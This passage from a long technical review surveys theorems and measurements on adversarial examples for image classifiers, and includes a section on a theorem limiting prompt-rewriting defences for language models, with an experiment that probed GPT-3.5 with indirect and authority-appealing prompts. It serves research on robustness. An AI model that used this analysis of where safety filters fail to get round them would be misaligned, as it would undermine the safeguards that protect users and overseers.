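Adversarial examples also seem to depend on inputs that a receiver has never had to deal with. Wiyatno and colleagues report one explanation, that the adversary's changes push an image outside the small region of possible images that natural ones occupy. Training corrects a network's responses inside that region but not outside it, much as selection does not act on an oystercatcher's response to giant eggs. Laan and de Polavieja's plumage fooled several networks, and Szegedy and colleagues similarly found that one altered image could fool a second network.

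But supernormal stimuli are usually large, visible changes, and they tend to exaggerate a feature that already matters to the receiver, such as the size of an egg. The change that made a network call a panda a gibbon was invisible to people. Even the birds that Laan and de Polavieja produced with a method for making adversarial examples were conspicuously coloured. Supernormal stimuli have more in common with the "rubbish" images that networks confidently label, since those too can lie far from any natural image.

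Adversarial examples are also more general than visual illusions or supernormal stimuli. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out that an adversary can make an adversarial example from an arbitrary image, whereas every known visual illusion needs a particular arrangement of shapes or a particular viewpoint. Supernormal stimuli are similarly limited. A giant egg fools an oystercatcher that is ready to incubate, but it does not offer a way to disguise any object as any other.

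A receiver could stop many supernormal stimuli by refusing to respond to anything far outside its experience, though it would also reject some unusual but genuine signals. This would do little against a change too small to make an image look unusual. The success of such small changes is also hard to explain with the hidden-preference argument. Lack of testing can account for strange responses far from anything familiar, but the altered panda is almost identical to a photograph that the network classifies correctly. Explaining errors so close to familiar images requires assumptions about how the images or the network's responses are arranged, and several theorems on small perturbations start from such assumptions.

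## Theorems that adversarial examples must exist, and what they assume

Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, every classifier has adversarial examples. The proofs do not depend on how the classifier works, so they would apply to a brain as well as a neural network. If the assumptions held for natural images, every visual system that classifies such images would have inputs that fool it.

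The theorems treat an input as a point in space. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label. An image has an adversarial example if it lies within a distance ε of a region with a different label, so the question is how many images lie that close to a border.

### Almost everywhere is near the equator

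The simplest case is a sphere. Give it a radius of 1 and measure distance along its surface, so that the equator is about 1.57 from either pole. If we pick points on the surface at random, the share that fall in the northern half or within 0.1 of it depends heavily on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Share in the northern half or within 0.1 of it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
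| 3,072 | all but about 15 in a billion |

This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each square averages 1/3,072, so a typical point is only about 0.018 above or below the equator. Very few are as far away as 0.1. Any direction can serve as north, so for any equator we choose, almost every point lies close to it.

In some high-dimensional spaces, every set of moderate size lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. If we take any set that covers at least half the sphere and add all the points within ε of it, the expanded set is at least as large as a hemisphere expanded in the same way. This result is called the isoperimetric inequality.

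### A proof that nearly every image is vulnerable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this fact into a theorem about classifiers. Suppose that one of the labels is "cat" and that the classifier gives it to at most half of an n-dimensional sphere. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The points with other labels cover at least half the sphere.
2. Expand that set by ε. It now covers at least as much as an expanded hemisphere, which is at least 1 − √(π/8) exp[−(n − 1)ε²/2] of the sphere.
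3. A cat image is safe only if its label is "cat" and every point within ε has the same label. All safe images therefore lie outside the expanded set, in a region that covers at most √(π/8) exp[−(n − 1)ε²/2] of the sphere.
4. Cat images may be more common in that region than elsewhere. Let V be their peak density, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. The share of cat images in the region is then at most V times the region's share of the sphere.

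The safe share of cat images is therefore at most

V √(π/8) exp[−(n − 1)ε²/2].

The classifier either already gets each of the others wrong or can be made to by a change of at most ε.

When n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1 (about 6% of the typical distance between two random points), at most 1.3 cat images in ten million are safe if V is 1. If cats fill one half of the sphere evenly and dogs the other, V is 2 and the limit rises to 2.7 in ten million, even though a classifier that splits the sphere at the equator makes no errors on unaltered images.

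Once V exceeds about 7.4 million, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing. A density that high is easy to reach in high dimensions. On an ordinary globe, a cap that extends one radian (about 57 degrees) from its centre covers 23% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, such a cap covers less than one part in 10²⁰⁰, so a class confined to it has a V above 10²⁰⁰. The class could still be very varied, since two of its images could be farther apart than two random points usually are.

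The theorem also applies to the true labels, because a perfect labelling of every possible image is itself a classifier. In the example with two halves, an image that crosses the equator really does become an image of a dog. Provided true cats also take up at most half the sphere, V can be low only if a small change can turn nearly any cat into something that isn't one. If small changes never alter what a cat image shows, V must be above 7.4 million, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a classifier to make a mistake when a change leaves the true label the same.

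### Starting from the errors a classifier already makes

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019) avoid this difficulty in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* by counting an altered input as an error only if the classifier's label is wrong for the altered input itself. They start from the classifier's *error region*, the set of inputs it misclassifies, and ask how many other inputs lie near it.

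Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie more than b away from a set containing half of all inputs. Concentration of measure means that α(b) falls quickly as b grows. Suppose that the classifier's error rate is higher than α(b). If half of all inputs were more than b from any error, then every error would be more than b from that half, and the error rate could be at most α(b), which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error, and all but at most α(b′) of them lie within b + b′ of one.

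If inputs are spread evenly over the 3,072-dimensional sphere and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong, at least 99% of inputs lie within a distance of 0.104 of a misclassified one. Justin Gilmer and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for data on two concentric spheres. Elvis Dohmatob later extended the approach to more general curved spaces and used it to relate a classifier's ordinary accuracy to its robust accuracy.

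We can state the general result compactly. Let h(e, ε) be the smallest share of inputs that any set containing a share e can cover once it has been expanded by ε. Then

robust risk ≥ h(error rate, ε).

This inequality holds for any data, but it is alarming only if h is much larger than the error rate. It also gives no information about a classifier that makes no errors.

### Pixels, generators and chosen mistakes

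Real images do not lie on a sphere. If each brightness value runs from 0 to 1, they lie in a cube, and Shafahi and his colleagues proved a similar theorem for that case. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the safe share of a class is at most

U exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the class's peak density relative to an even spread over the cube. This version comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who corrected a misprint in the original. If U is 1 and ε is 2, at most 2.8 images in ten million are safe. In 3,072 dimensions, a change of that size alters each value by about 9 of 256 brightness levels on average.

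Natural images are far from evenly spread among all possible images, since random pixels nearly always look like static. Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi (2018) instead assumed that a generator produces images from a list of random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve. By concentration of measure, 99.87% of all lists lie within 3 units of any set that contains half the lists by probability. If changing the list by one unit never changes the image by more than L, and no label covers more than half the lists, a change of 3L is enough to give almost any image a different label.

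This result can hold even if natural images occupy a tiny part of pixel space. Its weakness is that L may be large. Suppose that the generator produces cats and dogs equally often, and that every cat differs from every dog by at least w. Almost every list for a cat lies within 3 units of a list for a dog, so L must be at least w/3. The theorem's bound on the change needed to fool a classifier, 3L, is then at least w, which is enough to turn some cat into a dog. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that resists smaller changes.

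An exploiter usually needs a particular mistake, since most wrong answers would not benefit it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that forcing a chosen label need not be much harder than forcing any error. If the target label takes up a share v of the cube, the points within an extra distance of √[ln(1/v)/π] from it fill at least half the cube, and the usual argument then applies. For a label that takes up a thousandth of the cube, this extra distance is about 1.5 in any number of dimensions, compared with 55 for the cube's longest diagonal in 3,072 dimensions.

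They also tested this on trained networks. Making a network give a particular wrong answer took a change two to four times as large, on average, as making it give any wrong answer, measured by mean squared error (the average of the squared changes in brightness). For images of vegetable seeds, the ratio fell from 3.8 at 64 by 64 pixels to about 2.3 at 400 by 400. For AI-generated images, which the networks had to match to the program that made them, the ratio showed no steady trend with image size.

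Some recent theorems apply only to particular kinds of network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks whose connection strengths are random. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that such networks have adversarial examples whose distance from the original image is roughly 1/√d of that image's length, where d is the number of values in the image. For 3,072 values, that is about 2%. A single step along the gradient finds one, so the search takes little computation here too. The proof requires that the number of layers be fixed and that their width not grow too much from one layer to the next. These networks are untrained, and training might remove the weakness.

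### Robust classifiers need concentrated data

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) responded to the impossibility theorems by asking what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They concluded that the data must be *concentrated*, meaning that almost all of the probability lies in a tiny part of the input space. This differs from concentration of measure, despite the similar name. Data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere show strong concentration of measure but are not at all concentrated in this sense.

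The proof begins with a classifier whose robust risk is at most δ. For at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of the images must then be safe, so they lie at least ε inside the border of the region with that label. Pal and colleagues place the data inside a ball of radius 1, well away from its surface, and show that removing a layer of thickness ε leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. With ε = 0.1, at most 73% remains in three dimensions, but less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰ remains in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of that class's images must fit into the remaining volume.

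Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if each class's data is concentrated and the classes are far enough apart. Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes might be concentrated in the same place. Suppose that each class has a core containing all but a share δ of its images, and that at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of another class's core. A classifier can assign each label to everything within ε of that class's core, leaving out any overlaps. An adversary can then fool this classifier on at most δ + γ of images. The distance has to be 2ε because each core needs a margin of ε, and the margins must not overlap.

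They illustrate the argument with a sphere. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P, with every distance up to 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. The density of class 1 grows without limit near P, so V is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing.

Pal and colleagues say that a classifier with its boundary at the edge of class 1 is robust, but their appendix shows that its robustness is limited. An adversary with budget ε can fool it on a fraction ε/0.1 of class 1, which is a tenth of the class at ε = 0.01 and all of it at ε = 0.1.

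The problem is where the border is, because the same data allow a much better classifier. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of class 2 lies near the equator, about 1.57 from P. If we move the border out to 0.8 from P, an adversary with a budget of 0.7 can't push any of class 1 across it, and can push across only about 4 in 100,000 images from class 2. Class 2 is safe even though it isn't concentrated, because the classifier gives it more than half the sphere. Pal and colleagues' requirement applies to at least one class, and to all of them only when the classes are equally common and δ is small enough. Their volume argument needs some adjustment here because it concerns a ball, not the surface of a sphere.

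Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for handwritten digits, assuming that the images of each digit lie near a flat surface of few dimensions. It labelled about 97% of unaltered digits correctly. They compared it with randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and picks the most common label. Changes that provably could not alter their own classifier's answers reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing. This comparison favours their method, and other changes fooled their classifier but not the smoothed one. The comparison still shows that a classifier can withstand some fairly large changes by using the structure of its data.

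### What the image datasets show

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested how vulnerable classifiers must be because of concentration of measure on two standard datasets, MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes). In effect, they estimated h, the smallest share of images that an error region of a given size can reach.

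They could not check every possible error region. For budgets that limit the change to any one brightness value, they grouped the most tightly clustered images into boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. This keeps the errors away from the dense clusters, so expanding the region reaches few additional images. They chose the boxes using training images and measured the results on separate test images. The error regions contained about 1% of MNIST images and 5% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images.

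| Dataset | Largest change to any value | Robust risk of the best region found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 5.9% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 13.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% |

They then compared their regions with the best trained classifiers they knew of, matching the error rates on unaltered images as closely as they could:

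| Dataset and budget | Robust risk of the best region found | Robust risk of a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per value | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance 1.5 | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 29.2% | 53.0% |

In the first row, the trained classifier is already close to the estimated limit. In the other two, concentration of measure explains only part of the classifier's vulnerability. The true limits may be lower, since a better search can find a region with lower robust risk. For one Euclidean budget on MNIST, an earlier method had found a region with a robust risk of 23.4%, and Mahloujifar and colleagues found one with 10.1%. Two members of the team, Xiao Zhang and David Evans, refined the estimates in papers they co-wrote in 2021 and 2022. The first paper used regions with flat borders, and the second allowed for images whose correct label is uncertain.

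These figures describe hypothetical classifiers that correctly label every possible image outside the chosen region. Mahloujifar and colleagues did not build one, and they note that training one might be very hard or even infeasible. The measurements show that concentration of measure does not force the high robust risks of existing classifiers, but not that lower risks are achievable in practice.

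Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated the data are in three collections of larger images: vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures. For each class, they fitted the smallest box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images varied most. The box's volume was about exp(−λn), where n is the number of brightness values. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. At the lower resolution, the box for a typical class filled less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube of all possible images.

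With data this concentrated, the theorem for the cube guarantees very little. Even at λ = 0.80, it guarantees adversarial examples only if the adversary can change brightness values by an average of about half their full range. Actual attacks on the networks often succeeded with average changes of 1% or less.

The volumes are rough estimates because the seed and food collections had only 300 to 500 photographs per class. The researchers rotated, cropped and otherwise altered these to produce at least 30,000, but new photographs might not fit in the same boxes. Even so, the boxes would have to be larger by an astronomical factor to make the theorem useful. A greater gap in the evidence is that nobody has measured whether the classes are far enough apart for Pal and colleagues' guarantee. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this measurement generally intractable for real images.

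### Does higher resolution make images easier to attack?

Shafahi and his colleagues showed that large images are not inherently more vulnerable than small ones, even though the exponent in the sphere theorem grows with n. Their example enlarges a 28-by-28 digit by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. The new image has b² times as many dimensions, but a classifier can average each block and classify the result as it would the original digit. Averaging divides the size of any change by at least b, so fooling this classifier takes a change at least b times as large. The enlarged image is also b times as far from an all-black image, so the relative vulnerability is the same. The greater concentration of the data cancels out the effect of the extra dimensions.

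Ordinary networks became easier to fool when Shafahi and his colleagues enlarged the digits in this way. Networks trained on adversarial examples behaved as the theorem predicts: the change needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled. The ordinary networks' weakness therefore came from their training. When the researchers compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs of nearly the same dimension, the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without training on adversarial examples. The researchers suggest this is because photographs are more varied and hence less concentrated.

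In the 2026 experiments, higher resolution did make natural images easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, some with defences, on their three collections and examined the most robust network at each resolution. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared error needed to fool that network on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures. Yet the data became more concentrated as resolution rose, which should, if anything, have made robustness more attainable.

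Larger photographs contain new detail, unlike enlarged digits, and a network may come to rely on details that an adversary can easily alter. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where the networks probably had to rely on weak cues. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of neural networks. Part of the explanation may be that robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn.

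### Answering "don't know"

The theorems assume that the classifier labels every point, including the vast majority that look like static. Shafahi and his colleagues point out that a classifier could instead answer "don't know" for most of the space. The regions with real labels might then be small and far apart, so no small change could turn one label into another.

However, an adversary could still push images into the "don't know" region. The proof for the sphere already covers this case, because it only requires that the points not labelled "cat", whether they are labelled "dog" or "don't know", make up at least half the sphere.

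Suppose the cores of two classes are a distance D apart, and the classifier gives any input within r of a core that core's label and otherwise refuses to answer. An adversary needs a change larger than r to force a refusal and at least D − r to force the wrong label. If D is 1 and r is 0.5, the classifier withstands any change smaller than 0.5 and never needs to refuse between the cores. Reducing r to 0.1 raises the change needed for a wrong label to 0.9, but a change of just over 0.1 now forces a refusal.

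Abstaining therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, as a stricter acceptance threshold does. A bank loses little by refusing a doctored cheque, but some adversaries benefit from refusals. For example, a competitor may want a shop's automated assistant to turn away real customers.

### The choice of distance

The guarantees also depend on how we measure the size of a change. For example, a classifier might label an image "bright" if its first brightness value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. If images are spread evenly over the cube and the adversary can change each value by at most 8/255, it can flip the label of only about 6% of images, those whose first value is already within 8/255 of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.7. An adversary allowed to make any change up to that length can flip the label of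 every image by changing the first value alone.

This is why the cube theorem guarantees little when the budget limits the change to each value, even for evenly spread data. Shafahi and his colleagues found sets that nearly match their bound, so a better proof could not improve it much. Attacks under such budgets still work well in practice. Shafahi's team made a standard network label a cat "traffic light" with 96% confidence by changing each value by at most 0.05. They got the same label with changes limited to a Euclidean distance of 10, and with changes of any size to at most 5,000 pixels.

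For text, the nearest equivalent is the number of words the adversary replaces. The 2019 theorem on error regions covers this case if each word is drawn independently. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, replacing at most 96 words would then be enough to turn 99% of 1,000-word texts into ones it misclassifies. But words in real writing depend heavily on their neighbours, so applying the theorem to real texts would require evidence that they have similar concentration of measure.

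Many deceptions, such as cuckoo eggs, patterned spectacle frames and planted instructions, are not small changes to a genuine signal. A proof that small changes cannot fool a receiver would therefore not rule out these attacks. An attacker who is free to make large changes would also gain little from a proof that small ones can work.

Shafahi and his colleagues conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question. Every classification task has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the adversary's strength and the measure of distance. They add that for complex images the limits may be far worse than people would intuitively expect. The later measurements have weakened the support for that warning since 2018, at least the support from concentration of measure.

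### A theorem about language models

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved an impossibility theorem about defences that rewrite a prompt before a language model receives it. Suppose that every prompt x has a harm score f(x), and that a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The rewriting defence D turns each prompt into another. Bhatt and colleagues proved that D cannot have all three of these properties:

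- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Every rewritten prompt is safe.

The proof requires that some prompts score above τ and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it cannot be divided into two separate pieces. Some prompt z on the edge of the safe region must then score exactly τ. Safe prompts arbitrarily close to z stay unchanged, so by continuity z must stay unchanged too. Its score therefore remains τ, which is not below the threshold. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

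The failure that the basic theorem guarantees can be very slight. Suppose each prompt is a number x from 0 to 1, its harm score is x, and τ is 0.5. A defence could leave every x up to 0.5 unchanged and replace every larger x with 1 − x. This defence is continuous and makes every prompt safe except x = 0.5. If a score of 0.5 means a polite refusal, as Bhatt and colleagues suggest it might, the defence lets nothing harmful through.

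They derive a more worrying result under stronger assumptions. If the harm score rises steeply enough beyond z, compared with how fast the defence can lower it, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe. To test this, they scored prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid, arranged by how indirect each request was and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 squares they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then built a smooth defence that moved prompts mostly in directions that barely reduced their harm. The theorem predicted that three squares would stay unsafe. All three did, and 65 others were also unsafe with the defence in place.

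That defence was deliberately poor. Bhatt and colleagues also tried discontinuous defences, which moved each prompt to a safer square within a certain range. With a range of eight squares, no unsafe squares remained. They did not test whether the replacement prompts would still be useful.

Real prompts are made of separate symbols, so continuity may not be a natural requirement. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues proved that any defence that leaves safe prompts alone and makes all others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This hardly limits defences, since a filter can replace every harmful request with the same harmless sentence. The theorems do not cover defences that reject prompts outright, check the model's output or change the model's training. They also do not cover defences that use information about who wrote each instruction, because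 the harm score depends only on the prompt.

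## Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to learn

A network can learn to resist attacks on the photographs it trains on and still fail on many new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network to withstand small changes to CIFAR-10 photographs. It resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of its test images.

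As the work on concentrated data showed, a much better classifier may exist. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why nobody had found one:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. There is enough data, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet.

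Later work suggested two more possible causes: networks may be too small, or they may rely on fragile features because those features help them classify ordinary images.

### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can take far more examples than ordinary learning, even on a very simple task. In their task, each input is a list of d numbers. In one class, each number has its own average, typically about 1 in size, and in the other class that average has the opposite sign. Each number also has random noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4), so when d is large, each number is mostly noise.

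One labelled example is enough to classify new inputs with 99% accuracy. The learner uses the example as its estimate of the class averages and checks whether a new input agrees with it overall. The noise largely cancels out over thousands of numbers. But an adversary who can shift every number by ε can push them all against the learner's estimate at once, including where that estimate is only noise, and the shifts add up.

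Averaging n examples divides the noise in the estimate by √n, so more data restores robustness. For budgets up to about ¼, the number of examples needed lies between

c ε²√d / log d and c′ ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm. Doubling the budget roughly quadruples the examples needed. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so it would need about seven times as many examples.

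The extra data are not always necessary. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all 1 or −1, much like the mostly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. Rounding each altered value back to 1 or −1 undoes small changes, and robust learning then takes no more data than ordinary learning. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can sometimes widen the difference in performance between robust and ordinary models instead of closing it.

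Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn gave a more general reason to doubt that data are the main obstacle. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can find one almost as good using a number of examples proportional to log N. Schmidt's task has about 2ᵈ candidates, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But the method compares every candidate, and there are about 10⁹²⁵ of them when d = 3,072.

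### Classifiers that no fast algorithm can find

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which a large family of algorithms has no shortcut that avoids checking every candidate. These *statistical query* algorithms learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. They include most standard methods, such as the gradient descent used to train neural networks.

In this task, an accurate classifier is easy to learn, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust one. But the number of queries needed to learn a robust classifier grows exponentially with d, even if the classifier only has to withstand tiny changes. The proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. It does not cover methods outside the family, such as nearest-neighbour classification, though Bubeck and colleagues expect those to fail too.

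A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covers every polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The learning task is to distinguish random strings of bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random.

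A robust classifier exists because the generator can produce so few strings. With seeds of 500 bits and outputs of 1,000 bits, it can produce at most 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Fewer than one random string in two billion comes within 100 bits of any of them. A classifier that answers "generated" for anything within 50 bits of a possible output therefore makes almost no errors, even when an adversary changes up to 50 bits. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can do what this classifier does.

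Bubeck and colleagues then used a generator with a secret key, the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone with the key can classify strings quickly, but a learner who sees only examples does little better than guessing. This holds if the *quadratic residuosity assumption* is true, which states that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell which numbers are perfect squares modulo the large number without knowing its factors. Finally, they added the correct label to each input as an extra value. This makes ordinary classification trivial, but an adversary can alter that value and leave the learner with the hard problem.

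It is less clear how robust the fast classifier is. Bubeck and colleagues say it withstands changes about as large as the inputs, but *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) states that it corrects only a fixed number of altered bits.

### Whether the hardness assumptions still stand

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

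2^[O(n log log n / √(log n))]

for n variables. The exponent still grows almost in proportion to n, so this is far from polynomial time.

Neither of the 2018 hardness results depended on that hypothesis. The statistical query result relies on no conjecture, and the other relies on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. That assumption would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. But Fortnow (2026) judged in *Open No More* that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released earlier that month brought the P versus NP question closer to an answer.

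Quadratic residuosity faces more direct threats. Anyone who can factor the large number can break it, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor it. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the affected systems, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses extend to quadratic residuosity.

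If they do, another hard problem might take its place. One candidate comes from cryptography based on unstructured lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attacks on the mainstream systems of this kind. It found a faster quantum attack on lattices with additional structure, but that attack is far too slow to break current standards.

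The tasks in these theorems are artificial, which is a better reason to doubt that the theorems explain the weakness of image classifiers. There is no evidence that telling cats from dogs involves anything like a hidden cryptographic key, and Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out that people seem to classify images robustly. The theorems show that computational limits can keep a learner from finding a robust classifier, but they don't establish that this happens with photographs.

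Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes classifiers that can be fooled by small changes to an input, but an attacker with limited computing power is much less likely to find those changes. Here the first of the four claims about exploitation is true and the second is false.

### How large a network has to be

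Fitting n examples takes roughly n adjustable parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting noisy examples smoothly takes about nd parameters, where d is the dimension of each example. They measured smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant*, L, the steepest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. If a network outputs 1 for one label and −1 for the other, the input must change by at least 2/L to move the output from one to the other, so a small L guarantees robustness.

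The proof compares how many functions a network can represent with how unlikely each is to fit the data. Suppose that each example has a random label of 1 or −1. If the data show concentration of measure, the chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant L matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) appreciably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², so

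L ≥ √(nd/p),

again ignoring constants and logarithms.

With 10,000 examples of dimension 1,000, nd is 10 million. A network with 10,000 parameters can fit the examples only if L is at least about 32. With 10 million parameters, L can be about 1, so the guarantee can extend about 32 times as far.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so nd, the product of the two, is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that the images vary in perhaps 15 to 150 dimensions, which reduces the requirement to 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million larger photographs, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and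 Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative".

The proven guarantee is much weaker than the formula suggests. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the law with explicit constants. For 60,000 examples and 99% confidence, it applies only if the network's average squared error is at least 0.71 below the noise level. When labels run from −1 to 1, the noise level cannot exceed 1, and Bubeck and Sellke estimate it at a couple of per cent for MNIST. Squared error cannot be negative, so this version of the theorem does not apply to MNIST, though the formula may still describe how robustness changes with size.

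The law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training labels, so stopping the training before that point avoids it. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the law. L also measures the network's slope at its steepest point, even if that point is far from any real image. A network can fit its data while being almost flat on average, so a large L does not mean that most images are vulnerable. The law's reliance on concentration of measure is less of a problem, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to data without that property.

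### Whether accurate classifiers have to be fragile

Training for robustness often reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which this is unavoidable. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each one alone barely predicts the label, but their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class's average gives them exactly the same distribution as that class's weak features.

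An input's strong feature may indicate class A while its weak features indicate class B. Without an adversary, such an input almost certainly belongs to class B, and its strong feature is wrong. With an adversary, it probably belongs to class A, and the adversary has shifted its weak features. No classifier can give both answers. The second situation is 19 times as common as the first, because the strong feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. This leads to the theorem that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

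Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images do not overlap in this way. They compared each image with its nearest neighbour from another class and measured the largest difference in any one brightness value. If the smallest of these differences is more than twice the adversary's budget, the adversary cannot make two images from different classes identical, even by altering both.

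| Dataset | Twice the typical budget | Smallest difference between training images | Smallest difference between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) also found that the 200 classes of another collection, Tiny ImageNet, are separated.

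Yang and colleagues proved that if whole classes are separated like this, labelling each image by the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust. But they measured separation only between the images in the datasets, not between whole classes. And separation doesn't make such a classifier easy to learn. Photographs of two different dogs can also differ greatly in at least one of their thousands of brightness values, so a photograph of a new dog may be no closer to those of known dogs than to those of known cats. The measurements undermine the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict, but they don't show how to achieve both.

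### Useful features that people cannot see

Real photographs do contain fragile features of the kind Tsipras and colleagues described. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an adversary can destroy or reverse that correlation with a small change.

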